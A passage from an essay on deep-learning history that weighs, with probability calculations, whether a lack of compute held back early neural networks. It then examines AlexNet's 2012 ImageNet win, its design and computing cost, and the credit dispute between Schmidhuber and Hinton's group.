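| Chinese handwriting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Traffic signs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All four | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

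The numbers rise down each column because the results are correlated. Any luck or skill that helped IDSIA's networks on digits, such as an exceptional programmer, would probably help on signs as well. With this correlation included, the four results multiply the odds of the compute explanation by only about 13, and by 1.8 for general vision. If the results were independent and each were three times as likely under the compute explanation, as the digit result is, they would multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81.

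| Probability of the compute explanation beforehand | Small images, correlation ignored | Small images | General vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 77% | 31% |
| 50% | 99% | 93% | 65% |

A sceptic who started at 20% should therefore have accepted the compute explanation for small images, but could reasonably have continued to doubt it for vision in general. The speech results also deserve some weight because other laboratories produced them on a different kind of data. If they were one and a half times as likely under the compute explanation, the sceptic's 31% for vision in general becomes 41%. Different inputs would change these figures, but the answers for small images and general vision would still differ as long as a limit on general vision would have allowed success on small images.

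The comparison also leaves out the possibility that networks had mainly lacked data or good training methods. Suppose an observer initially gives a probability of one third to each of three explanations: a lack of compute, a lack of data or good methods, and a limit on small images. If the four results have a probability of 0.2 under the second explanation, the probability of the limit falls from 33% to 4%, while compute rises only to 55% and methods and data rise to 41%. The results were therefore much stronger evidence against the limit than for compute over methods and data.

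### AlexNet

At Toronto, Ilya Sutskever believed that a network's performance would improve with more data. In 2011 he persuaded another graduate student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train a CNN on ImageNet, as Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Krizhevsky already had fast code for CIFAR-10. He extended it to use two graphics cards and spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom. Geoffrey Hinton supervised the project, and the network later became known as AlexNet.

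AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which again used Fisher vectors. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's 1.2 million images gave an error of 16.4%, and a single one had 18.2%, so either would also have won. On the 2010 test set, a single network had an error of 17.0% and the best published rival 25.7%, a difference of about 13,000 images. By comparison, the MNIST record set in 2010 beat the previous one by four images.

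Much of AlexNet's design was familiar. It had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, used max-pooling and shifted copies of the training images, and learned by backpropagation without pretraining. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe its layout as somewhat similar to that of an IDSIA CNN from 2011. It ran on two GTX 580s, the same model of graphics card that IDSIA had used for traffic signs.

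The 2012 ImageNet network added a much larger labelled dataset, much more arithmetic and several newer techniques. One label out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so the 1.2 million training labels carried about 12 million bits for 60 million weights. That is one bit for every five weights, compared with one for every 60 in IDSIA's largest MLP. It was still too little to prevent overfitting. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" states that much smaller networks would have been necessary without shifted and mirrored images.

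They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with probability one half each time the network processes a training image. Since a unit can't depend on any particular other unit being active, it has to learn features that are useful in combination with many different sets of units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so in effect it used computing power to make up for a shortage of labelled images. Rectified units saved computing power. If the sixfold speed-up measured on CIFAR-10 held here, the same network with tanh units would have taken about a month to train instead of five to six days.

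The gains from some smaller choices are known separately:

| Choice | Reduction in top-5 error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| More filters, spread over two cards instead of one | 1.2 |
| Adjusting each unit's output relative to its neighbours | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling squares | 0.3 |
| Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image | 1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | 1.8 |

If these gains were additive, a network with none of them would have had an error of about 22%, still well below the runner-up's. The first row comes closest to testing network size with the data held fixed. It shows a modest gain, and probably understates the effect because the smaller network kept a full-sized final convolutional layer.

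The arithmetic shows how much the cards mattered. From the published layer sizes, one image takes about 0.72 billion multiplications, or 4.3 billion operations once additions and the backward pass are included. Training ran for about 90 epochs:

90 × 1.2 million × 4.3 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 operations

Training AlexNet took about 40 times as much computation as training IDSIA's largest MLP, although AlexNet went through fewer images. A Core i7-920 running at half its theoretical peak would have taken about four months, or more than seven years with a program as slow as IDSIA's processor code. In a year of continuous use, Krizhevsky could have completed about sixty full training runs on the graphics cards, compared with three on a single well-programmed processor. Two students almost certainly could not have trained AlexNet without graphics cards, though a company with a thousand machines might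 have.

ImageNet 2012 provided the test that the sceptic about general vision had been missing. Suppose a win as large as the one there had a probability of 0.3 if networks could master ordinary photographs and 0.01 if they could not. The sceptic's probability that they could would then rise from 41% to 95%.

### Faster cards and larger datasets

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate had limited the size of their network. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". They still expected pretraining to help, especially if computing power grew faster than the amount of labelled data. Looking back in 2017, they said that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation, but they called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

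Their experiments support giving credit to both. A network with an extra layer, first trained on all 15 million images, had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary single network. Because that run had more images, more arithmetic and an extra layer, the 1.6-point improvement can't be divided among them.

The contests after 2012 allow a cleaner comparison because the main task kept the same kind of training set. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used CNNs, and the winner's error was 11.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning errors as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. So 1.2 million images were enough for far better results than AlexNet's. Once ImageNet existed, computing power and network design limited accuracy on this task more than a shortage of labels did. The later winners also used new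 architectures, so the gains did not come from faster GPUs alone.

### What IDSIA's contests had established

Researchers still dispute how much of this IDSIA had already shown. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that most vision and machine-learning researchers had largely forsaken CNNs until the 2012 contest. Schmidhuber called this misleading in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, because IDSIA's CNNs had won the traffic-sign contest the year before. Both can be right, since IDSIA was using CNNs when, as the ImageNet entries of 2010 and 2011 show, most vision researchers were not.

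In *2011*, a post updated in 2022, Schmidhuber (2021) argues that rectified units and dropout helped AlexNet but "are not really required to win vision contests", and that the one important task at the time was to speed up known training methods with graphics cards. Hsu, in an account that Hinton reviewed, in effect replies that the IDSIA wins were on smaller datasets and did not change the field. Hsu places four of those wins in 2011, but by Schmidhuber's own dates two of them came in 2012, so an observer at the end of 2011 could have known of only two.

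Schmidhuber is right about the contests that IDSIA won, since its networks used neither technique. But ImageNet had a thousand classes, and the network that won in 2012 was so large that it overfitted substantially without dropout. IDSIA did not enter in 2011 or 2012, so its wins elsewhere can't show whether speed alone would have been enough on ImageNet.
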